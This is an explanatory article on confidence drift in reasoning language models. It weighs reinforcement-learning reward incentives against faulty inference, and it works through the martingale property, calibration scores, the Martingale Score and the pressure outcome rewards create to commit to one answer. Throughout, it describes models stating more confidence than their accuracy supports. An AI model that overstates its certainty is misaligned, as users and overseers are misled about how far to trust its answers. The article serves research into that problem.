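# Why reasoning models' confidence drifts: reinforcement-learning incentives or faulty inference

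## Two explanations of drifting confidence

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought, or trace, before giving a final answer. Their confidence in that answer often changes as the trace grows, and often in a direction an observer could have predicted at the start. This predictable change is called confidence drift. One explanation is that models learn to drift from the rewards they receive during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. The other is faulty inference, meaning that models weigh their own reasoning badly regardless of those rewards.

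In an invented example of this pattern, a model has to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5. It writes that the first digit must be at least 1, does the count and gets 15. If a researcher interrupts the trace there and asks how likely 15 is to be right, the model answers 60%. Without the interruption, the model writes that it should double-check, repeats the same count, gets 15 again, writes that this looks right, and then repeats the check. When the researcher asks after these checks, the model answers 95%.

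The added text contains no new method or fact. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, call re-checking that leaves the answer unchanged confirmatory reflection, and distinguish it from corrective reflection, which replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Some rise in credence (the probability a model assigns to a claim or answer) may still be justified, since a second pass can expose an arithmetic slip, and finding none is mild evidence that the answer is right. But repeating the same method carries over any mistake in the set-up. And if a model at 60% credence could foresee that re-checking would bring it to 95%, it should have been at 95% already, because a coherent reasoner's expected future credence equals its present credence (the martingale property). He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, note that a justified update and a biased one can look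 identical in a single case, and that only a regularity across many cases tells them apart. They make this point about belief entrenchment, the predictable movement of credence further in the direction it already leaned.

### From text predictor to reasoning model

Developers begin by training a network to predict text and nothing else. The result, a base model, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

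$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model generates text by sampling a token, appending it and repeating. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with scraps of web metadata.

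Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, with the same objective as before. If the examples contain long traces full of pauses and re-checks, the model learns to write pauses and re-checks before any reward is used in training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a program scores each one as a whole, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model's confidence does not affect this reward, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation, and admitting ignorance scores no better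 than a wrong answer. Some developers add further terms. For example, the reward in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives 2 points for a correct answer and subtracts 2 for a wrong one, and 1 more point depends on whether the model puts its reasoning inside the required tags.

Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. For that reason, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as redistributing probability among responses that the starting model could already give. So a habit that looks like a product of reinforcement learning may have been present in a weaker form before that training.

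The training stages do not always come in the same order. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It trained another, R1, in four stages, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025): fine-tuning on thousands of conversational traces, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on a mix of reasoning and other material, and a final round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at human preferences. Comparing R1 with its base model therefore mixes the effects of all four stages.

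A common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) describes it, the algorithm samples a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the distance from the group's mean score as the training signal. That distance is the advantage of response *i*:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

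If the model answers the digit question eight times and gets two right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers it for the other six. (The usual formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which introduces a bias of its own.) If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

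In this basic form, the advantage applies to the whole response, so a decisive line of algebra and an idle remark about double-checking get the same advantage. An outcome reward does not directly depend on credence halfway through the trace, so it can produce drift only indirectly, for instance because traces that drift end in correct answers more often than the other traces in their group.

### Reading a model's credence

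Researchers cannot observe credence directly, so they use several substitutes. The simplest is stated confidence, the number or phrase that the model writes. A finer measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the different numbers it could write. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the confidence report begins with "0." and the researchers read the model's probability for each of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for the digit 8, and the researchers average the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by the digits' probabilities. A model split evenly between 8 and 9 gets a confidence of 0.90.

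Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples that end in the same answer. If 12 of 20 samples on the digit question end in the answer 15, the sampled confidence in 15 is 60%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) observes that this method scores a question rather than a particular trace. It also takes many times more computation than a single answer.

A third substitute is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over those tokens so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. This probability depends on the text before the answer, and their experiment holds the answer fixed while varying that text, from the bare question to the prompt that originally asked for a guess and a probability. Reasoning models add a difficulty, because once a trace has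 concluded that the answer is 15, the token "15" is almost certain to follow, however much doubt the earlier paragraphs contained. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes the general point that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across the whole trace, and the answer token captures only a small part of it.

Researchers track credence within a trace with a forced-answer probe, which means cutting the trace at some point and making the model answer immediately. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they draw several forced answers and record the share that match the full trace's answer. These eleven shares form a confidence trajectory. They call confidence premature when the trajectory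 is high from the beginning and progressive when it climbs gradually.

The details of the probe differ between studies. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses the probability the model assigns to the final answer among the multiple-choice options after each reasoning step, rather than a share of samples. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the answer's probability before any reasoning, leaving only the change caused by the trace.

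Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows what it would say at that point, which can differ from what it would say if it continued. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) illustrate this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* with two hypothetical traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. In the first, an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time, so further reasoning is expected to lower accuracy. In the second, it would be right 25% of the time, so further reasoning is expected to raise accuracy. A researcher could detect this difference by stopping the traces for an answer, but not by letting them run to the end many times.

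Two more methods use a second model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to predict the final answer from the network's internal activity partway through the trace. He and colleagues use only the text. A judge model, such as GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates the belief it expresses on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this method because they consider token probabilities and self-reports poorly calibrated, and because users of the model also have only the text to judge by.

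These readings can disagree about a single trace. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answers a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". The activation probe gives option B a probability of over 90% before the reasoning has properly begun. Yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times. Someone reading only the text would think it was still deciding. Resolving the dispute over drift therefore requires a distinction between internal credence, which forced answers, token probabilities and activation probes are meant to capture, and expressed credence, which stated confidence and judge ratings record.

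### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 70%, seven in ten should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it by sorting *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin *B* weighted by its size:

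$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence and the outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, the model behaves as it did on the digit problem. It gives 60% confidence when it first reaches each answer, and six of the ten answers are right. Confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is 0, and the Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The model then re-checks, keeps all ten answers and raises its confidence to 95% on each. Accuracy is still 60%, so the ECE rises to 0.35 and the Brier score to (6 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025) / 10, or about 0.36.

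The example also shows a weakness of ECE. The model initially got a perfect score by giving every answer 60% confidence, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score rewards that distinction. A model that put 100% on the six right answers and 0% on the rest would score 0, the best possible. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives the best average score. Using the negative of the Brier score as a reward therefore creates an incentive to report each answer's true chance of being right.

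Calibration and drift are separate properties. If nine or ten of the answers had been right all along, the rise to 95% would have improved the model's calibration, because the initial 60% was too low. But when the answers don't change, neither does their accuracy, so the early and late confidence figures cannot both be calibrated.

### Three hypotheses

Asking whether training or inference causes the drift conflates two questions. One is whether the model misreports its credence or updates it incorrectly, and the other is whether reinforcement learning created the fault. Separating these questions gives three main hypotheses.

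According to the reporting hypothesis, reinforcement learning distorts the confidence a model reports but leaves its internal credence sound. In the digit example, the model may have settled on 15 early and kept a steady credence in it, while training had taught it to write a doubtful opening, a round of checks and a confident close. The rise from 60% to 95% would then reflect only how the model learned to write.

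Under the trained-updating hypothesis, reinforcement learning distorts the updating itself. Each re-check actually makes the model more likely to answer 15, and by more than the check warrants, because training reinforced traces that behaved this way. Gai and colleagues describe one way this type of fault can arise. If a model rarely produces traces in which confidence builds gradually, reinforcement learning has few of them to reinforce and can end up favoring early commitment instead.

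The inherited-fault hypothesis holds that models update their confidence incorrectly even without reinforcement learning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen. An early guess becomes part of the text that every later token depends on, so later tokens tend to support it. The reasoning model then bases its confidence on how consistent the trace has become. Its confidence therefore grows without any gain in accuracy, which depends only on the initial guess. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that confidence follows consistency and that the guess stays fixed, though they acknowledge that real models do revise their guesses. They also suggest that training on human preferences could amplify the effect, which would combine an inherited fault with a trained one.

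According to the trained-updating hypothesis, rewards during training cause the model to weigh its own reasoning badly. This is both a training explanation and an inference failure, so the usual choice between the two is too coarse. Neither evidence that models update badly nor evidence that rewards matter counts against the hypothesis. It differs from the inherited-fault hypothesis on when the bad updating began.

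The hypotheses part ways on four tests.

| Test | Reporting hypothesis | Trained-updating hypothesis | Inherited-fault hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, same task | Little drift in either reading | Little drift in either reading | Drift already present, internally as well |
| Longer reinforcement learning | Stated confidence drifts more; internal credence stays sound | Drift grows in both readings | Drift stays roughly the same |
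| Changed reward | Stated confidence changes; internal credence does not | Drift changes in both readings | Drift persists unless the new reward trains against it |
| Internal against stated credence | The two come apart | The two move together | The two move together |

Each of these tests has limitations. A base model seldom writes a long, orderly trace, so a fair comparison may have to give it another model's trace and measure its credence at points along the way. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning is a better baseline than the base model, since supervised fine-tuning could have introduced the drift. Weak drift in a base model would also be hard to interpret. If reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among existing behaviours, we should expect the base model to have a weak tendency that training then strengthens, and the two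 updating hypotheses would each be partly right. Tests of longer training are also confounded, because a model that has become better at the task has good reason to be more confident.

Removing the suspected part of the original reward and retraining from the same starting point is a more informative test of what causes drift than adding a penalty for overconfidence. If drift does not appear after the removal, that part of the reward was needed to produce it. If drift shrinks after the penalty is added, the result shows that training can repair the fault, which is compatible with all three accounts of its origin.

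Comparing a model's internal credence with its stated credence can isolate the reporting hypothesis, but it cannot separate the other two hypotheses, which both predict that internal and stated credence move together. A gap between the two credences can also come from the measurement, because forcing an answer interrupts the model in a way that ordinary use does not, and an activation probe is a trained predictor that makes its own errors.

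## Measuring drift and separating it from legitimate learning

Confidence that rises over a trace may only mean that the model has learned something. To call the rise drift, a researcher has to show that an observer could have predicted it from the credence at the start. The martingale property states this condition exactly. Take a claim fixed in advance, such as "the answer is 15", and let $b_t$ be the model's credence in it at one point of the trace and $b_{t+1}$ its credence at the next. The property requires that

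$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1}-b_t \mid b_t\,]=0$$

A Bayesian reasoner, which updates by the rules of probability, meets this requirement because its present credence already averages over everything it might find next. In the digit problem, suppose the model gives 15 a credence of 0.6 and is about to count again by a different method. If 15 is right, the second count will agree with it 90% of the time. If 15 is wrong, a shared mistake will still make the counts agree half the time. The model should expect agreement with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. By Bayes' rule, agreement would raise its credence to 0.54 / 0.74, or about 0.73, and disagreement would lower it to 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two credences average 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, the credence the model started with.

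Credence here is nearly three times as likely to rise as to fall, which is consistent with Bayesian updating because the falls are larger. A Bayesian cannot expect their credence to rise on average. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) shows this for estimates of a patient's risk, and the same argument applies generally. A credence is a probability given the evidence so far, and averaging the later probabilities over the evidence still to come gives back the earlier one. Once a doctor has taken a test result into account, for example, their belief has no systematic tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

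### Rises that involve no error

A badly chosen graph can make a perfect reasoner look biased. Suppose a model gives credence 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B, that these credences are accurate, and that further reasoning then reveals the truth. In 60% of such cases the truth is A, and credence in the eventual answer goes from 0.6 to 1. In the other 40% the truth is B, and it goes from 0.4 to 1. The average opening credence in the eventual answer is

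$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

and the average closing credence is 1. A graph of credence in the final answer would climb from 0.52 to 1, although the model made no mistake. Credence in A, the claim fixed beforehand, ends at 1 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the rest, which averages to the original 0.6.

The graph climbs because the claim it tracks was picked in hindsight, once the model's final answer was known. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) shows that a Bayesian's credence in any hypothesis stays level when averaged over everything the Bayesian considers possible, but rises with each informative observation when averaged only over the cases where the hypothesis is true. In the A and B example, the final answer is always the true one, so the graph shows average credence in a true hypothesis, which has to rise.

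Graphs of credence in the final answer therefore overstate drift. Gai and colleagues identify premature confidence from trajectories of this type, which record agreement with the answer at the end of the trace.

A better method is to compare average confidence in the currently leading answer with how often that answer is correct. In the example, both rise from 60% to 100%. If a reasoner is calibrated throughout, the two averages match at every point, so confidence can rise only as fast as accuracy. A rise in confidence is suspect if accuracy doesn't keep up, or if credence in a claim chosen beforehand moves, on average, in a direction that could be predicted from its starting value. The model whose confidence rose from 60% to 95% as it re-checked its answer, with no gain in accuracy, is suspect for the first reason.

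### Accuracy and commitment along the same trace

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured both quantities in five open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subject categories). They applied a forced-answer probe at every tenth of each trace's length and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. They measured commitment as the probability, at each point, of the letter the model favours once it has the whole trace.

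| Model | GPQA Diamond: accuracy with no trace → full trace | Final commitment | MMLU-Pro: accuracy with no trace → full trace | Final commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% → 54.4% | 95.0% | 40.4% → 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% → 49.0% | 73.3% | 43.1% → 61.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% → 62.5% | 98.6% | 50.4% → 76.6% | 97.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6% → 65.7% | 99.9% | 42.5% → 74.6% | 99.8% |
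| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3% → 73.1% | 100.0% | 46.4% → 79.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy and commitment rose together along the traces. Qwen3-8B's figures are odd because about 27% of its traces contain a formatting command that draws a box around the answer, which skews the forced answer towards the letter A.

The accuracy gains depended on the content of the traces. When Ballon and colleagues replaced a trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed within about four points of the no-trace level. A trace from a different question did no better, and it lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 18 points. The question's own trace with its tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points, compared with 18 to 33 for the intact trace. Much of the rise in commitment therefore accompanies real progress on the question.

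The models became overconfident as they reasoned. With the full trace, gpt-oss-120b put almost all its probability on one answer on GPQA Diamond but was right 73% of the time. Confidence also rose on wrong answers. Early in the trace, the models were 5 to 15 points more confident when right than when wrong on GPQA Diamond, and 10 to 30 points on MMLU-Pro. By the end, their answers had improved, but this gap had nearly vanished in every model except Qwen3-8B, making confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

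The probe itself probably causes part of that overshoot, because the answer token tends to follow whatever the trace has just concluded. The 27-point gap for gpt-oss-120b is miscalibration at the end of the trace, and it is drift only if the gap was smaller earlier.

In the same study, Ballon and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b partial traces on which gpt-oss-20b had answered a GPQA Diamond question incorrectly. When forced to answer at once, the larger model repeated the wrong answer 56% of the time and was right 19% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it repeated the error 28% of the time and was right 55% of the time. Some improvement is expected because the sample contains only traces that had gone wrong. Even so, an immediate answer can reflect the text so far much more than the conclusion the model would reach if it continued.

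### The Martingale Score

Comparing confidence with accuracy requires an answer key. He and colleagues wanted a test that also works on questions without one, so they checked whether the starting credence predicts the change. For each update they take the credence before it, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and the change $\Delta b$, and fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

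The Martingale Score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. The martingale property requires the average change to be zero at every starting credence, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues interpret as belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high and low credences tend to converge.

They applied the score in three domains. In forecasting, the models estimated the chances of events from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The models also considered contested opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views and invite counterarguments. Finally, they acted as area chairs for a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept papers, using abstracts and reviews from OpenReview.

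The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each ran under three conditions: no system prompt, a critical-thinking prompt that told it to consider that it might be wrong, and a prior-conforming prompt that told it to argue only for its existing belief. The experiments with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning covered 54 settings. In the main experiments, GPT-4o acted as the judge and rated every reasoning step.

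The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 settings, and statistically significant at the 5% level in 48 of those. The three negative slopes all occurred on OpenReview, under the prior-conforming prompt. The mean slope was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.103 on ChangeMyView and 0.086 on OpenReview. The OpenReview figure matches an average of absolute values; with signs kept, the average is 0.057.

He and colleagues also ran a version in which two copies of a model debated each other. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate slopes differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative.

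If two ChangeMyView claims start at credences of 0.8 and 0.3, a slope of 0.103 predicts that the gap between them will widen by 0.103 × 0.5, or about 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.55. The slope alone does not determine whether the first rises or the second falls, which also depends on the intercept $\beta_0$. If the predicted change is zero at a credence of 0.5, the first claim rises by 0.03 to 0.83 and the second falls by 0.02 to 0.28. With the forecasting slope of 0.037, the gap would widen by only 0.02.

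These are changes per reasoning step, and He and colleagues warn that they may add up over a trace. If the forecasting slope held for ten steps, the gap of 0.50 would grow to about 0.72. The ChangeMyView slope would push the same gap past 1 by the eighth step. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a slope that large cannot persist through a long trace. The scores are better evidence that entrenchment exists than of how much it shifts a belief by the end of a trace.

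One reason to think the score measures something real, at least in forecasting, is that it changes with instructions as it should. Averaged over the six models, the forecasting slope was 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. On ChangeMyView the averages fell in the same order but were closer together, at about 0.095, 0.100 and 0.112. The pattern did not hold on OpenReview, where the slope averaged about 0.09 with the critical-thinking prompt and with no prompt, and roughly zero with the prior-conforming prompt.

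The second reason is that, across forecasting set-ups, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score. In chain-of-thought forecasting, the fitted Brier score is slightly below 0.25 at a score of zero and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. Always guessing 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the fitted line puts forecasts at a score of 0.04 below that baseline in accuracy.

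This is a correlation across set-ups, and the prompt or model could affect both numbers, although He and colleagues still found the relation when they controlled for such factors. They acknowledge that they did not show it for OpenReview, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth. The slopes were steepest on ChangeMyView, which has no answer key, so nobody can check whether they reduced accuracy there.

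### What the slope can miss or distort

Entrenchment is only one way to violate the martingale property. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes confirmatory updating, which reinforces whatever the prior favours, from updating that pushes beliefs towards one state regardless of the prior. The Martingale Score is suited to detecting the first and can miss the second. If reasoning raises every credence by 0.1, the intercept is 0.1 and the slope is zero. If reasoning moves each prior credence *b* a tenth of the way to certainty, the change is 0.1 × (1 − *b*) and the slope is −0.1, so a bias towards "yes" would look like the opposite of entrenchment. Such a bias is one possible explanation for the three negative OpenReview slopes.

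This limitation matters for confidence in a model's own answers. The model started at 60% on all ten questions in the earlier set and ended at 95%. Because the starting credences don't vary, the regression cannot estimate a slope, even though every credence rose by 35 percentage points.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the average probabilities stay stable. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence and computed the exact probability of each option before every new answer, so they needed no judge. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt, most of the early shift disappeared. The model's own answers were the only text added during the sequence, so the early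 shift clearly violates the martingale property, although repeating an answer is much simpler than reasoning towards one. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the property but does not prove it.

Another test comes from economics. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the credence. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the A and B example, expected movement is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0, so the two match. When credence always goes from 0.6 to 0.95, movement is only 0.12 while uncertainty falls by 0.19, so the reasoner has become more certain than its changes of mind can justify. This test also has a gap, since it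 cannot detect errors in updating from a credence of exactly 0.5, and a reasoner that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass.

#### Errors in the measured credences

Random error in the measured prior pushes the Martingale Score down. The prior enters the regression twice, once as the predictor and once, with a minus sign, inside the change. If a judge happens to rate a prior too high, the prior looks high and the following change looks low, even when nothing moved. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe this problem in medical studies that relate a patient's first reading to later change. They give a correction due to the statistician Blomqvist, where *k* is the share of the variance in the first reading that comes from error:

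$$\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{measured}} + k}{1-k}$$

If measurement error made up 5% of the variance, a perfect Bayesian would show a slope of −0.05, and correcting for the error would raise the forecasting mean from 0.037 to about 0.09. Independent random error therefore cannot explain the positive slopes, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment. The correction assumes that the errors in the two readings are unrelated. If a judge rates a whole trace too high, it makes the same error in both readings, and the error cancels out when the change is calculated.

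The same bias can make a rational model appear to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for it in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a study of five frontier models that chose experiments in batches and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. They estimated the models' beliefs from their reasoning and, separately, from the experiments they chose. After the correction, the slopes were still negative at every step, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted, most of all after the first results.

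Those models overreacted to outside data, whereas He and colleagues studied how a model's beliefs change through its own reasoning. The same model could give too much weight to new results and also to its existing view when it has only its own text to go on.

Systematic error in the judge's ratings is harder to dismiss. The judge, GPT-4o, is told to give its own estimate as an independent observer, first before reading any reasoning and then after each step. The recorded prior is therefore partly GPT-4o's opinion of the question, and the slope partly reflects how GPT-4o responds to an argument. He et al. consider judge bias highly unlikely because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and of two people who each rated about 20 problems (0.88 and 0.72).

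This kind of agreement would not reveal a bias that all the raters share. If they all moved their opening estimates a tenth of the way towards 0.5 and then stopped making that adjustment, the first step of a trace that changed nothing would still show a slope of 0.11.

A similar problem can arise in the model's own credences. The martingale property concerns the change a reasoner should expect given its current credences, while the regression averages over real questions. The two agree only if initial credences match real frequencies, which Augenblick and Rabin assume in their standard case. Suppose that 80% of the claims to which a model initially assigns a credence of 0.6 are true. Sound reasoning would then raise its credence in them to 0.8 on average, and the error would be in the initial credence. This could produce positive slopes without any entrenchment, and He and colleagues did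 observe that updates moved slightly towards the truth on average. But if the slopes mostly came from correcting underconfident initial credences, we would expect steeper slopes to go with better forecasts, and in their data they went with worse ones.

The choice of models also limits how well the results can settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. He and colleagues state that they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Of the six models they tested, only DeepSeek R1 was trained this way, and it showed less entrenchment than the others. The other five are not base models, so their positive slopes cannot show whether the tendency was present before post-training.

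## Rewards for committing to one answer

Under an outcome reward, a model earns the most by always giving the most likely answer, even when that answer is doubtful. This is the simplest explanation for how reinforcement learning could make a model overconfident, and it follows from a short calculation.

Suppose a training set contains many counting questions like the digit problem, worded so loosely that leading zeros might or might not count. The answer key excludes leading zeros in 70% of these questions and accepts them in the other 30%, and nothing in the wording reveals which rule applies. For the digit problem itself, the answer is 15 without leading zeros and 21 with them. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that answer *a* is right, given everything the model can tell from the question, and let π(*a*) be the probability that the model gives that answer. With a reward of 1 for a right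 answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

This is an average of the *q*(*a*), weighted by how often the model gives each answer. It cannot exceed the largest *q*(*a*), which it reaches when the model always gives the most likely answer. A model that gives each answer with probability *q*(*a*) earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers 15 earns 0.70. The second model's sampled confidence in 15 is 100%, although that answer is right only 70% of the time.

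Training would move the model away from the matched odds. The average reward at those odds is 0.58, so the average advantage is 0.12 for the answer 15 and −0.28 for the answer 21. The next update makes 15 more likely and 21 less likely, and the same happens at any other split in which the model still gives both answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same argument for whole responses, saying that the reward-maximising model puts all its probability on the best-scoring text even if training explores every possible text equally. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, accordingly predicts that a right-or-wrong reward leads to overconfidence. *SanSi* (2026) adds that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability.

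Text prediction has a different optimum. A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next:

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the share of training texts that continue with answer *a*, and the loss is lowest when π = *q*. In the example, π = *q* gives a loss of 0.61, putting 99% on 15 gives 1.39, and putting 100% on 15 gives an infinite loss, because the model then assigns zero probability to an answer that does occur.

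Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a version of this argument that assumes less about the model. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and the effect of multiplying those probabilities by a common factor, then rescaling all the model's probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gave those texts too much or too little probability in total, some factor other than 1 would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end training with the right total. This only matches the model to its training text, so its probabilities equal its chance of being correct only to the extent that the text is correct equally often.

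The commitment argument works only when there are questions that the model cannot tell apart. Most mathematics questions have one right answer, so when a model samples eight responses to one question, training rewards the same answer every time. For that question *q* is 1, and certainty is correct. A model that had memorised every training question could be certain of all of them without being overconfident. The argument matters for questions the model cannot reliably solve, and for new questions if the model carries over a habit of concentrating on one answer.

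### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model, is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

To find its maximum, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero, with a constant to keep the total at 1. The logarithm of π(*a*) then equals the logarithm of π_ref(*a*) plus *q*(*a*)/β plus that constant, so

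$$\pi^*(a)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model matches the odds, with 70% on 15 and 30% on 21, and β is 0.1. The trained model's odds on 15 are then (0.7 / 0.3) × e⁴, or about 127 to 1, which is a probability of 99.2%, so the penalty has barely changed the outcome. Its effect depends on how large β is compared with the difference in success rates, as an example with closer rates shows.

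| β | Probability of the likelier answer when it is right 70% of the time | Probability of the likelier answer when it is right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 100% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which derives the same formula, notes that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That rules out complete certainty but allows 99.2%. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure to commit to one answer, and the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". Some recent training runs use little or no penalty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, set its coefficient to 0.001 when they trained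 a language model to forecast the outcomes of experiments, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, set it to zero when they trained one to forecast world events.

### Stated confidence that earns no reward

The calculation so far applies to a model's sampled confidence, which is how often it gives each answer. It does not apply to a confidence figure that the model writes beside its answer, because an outcome reward is the same whether the model writes "15, 60% sure" or "15, 95% sure".

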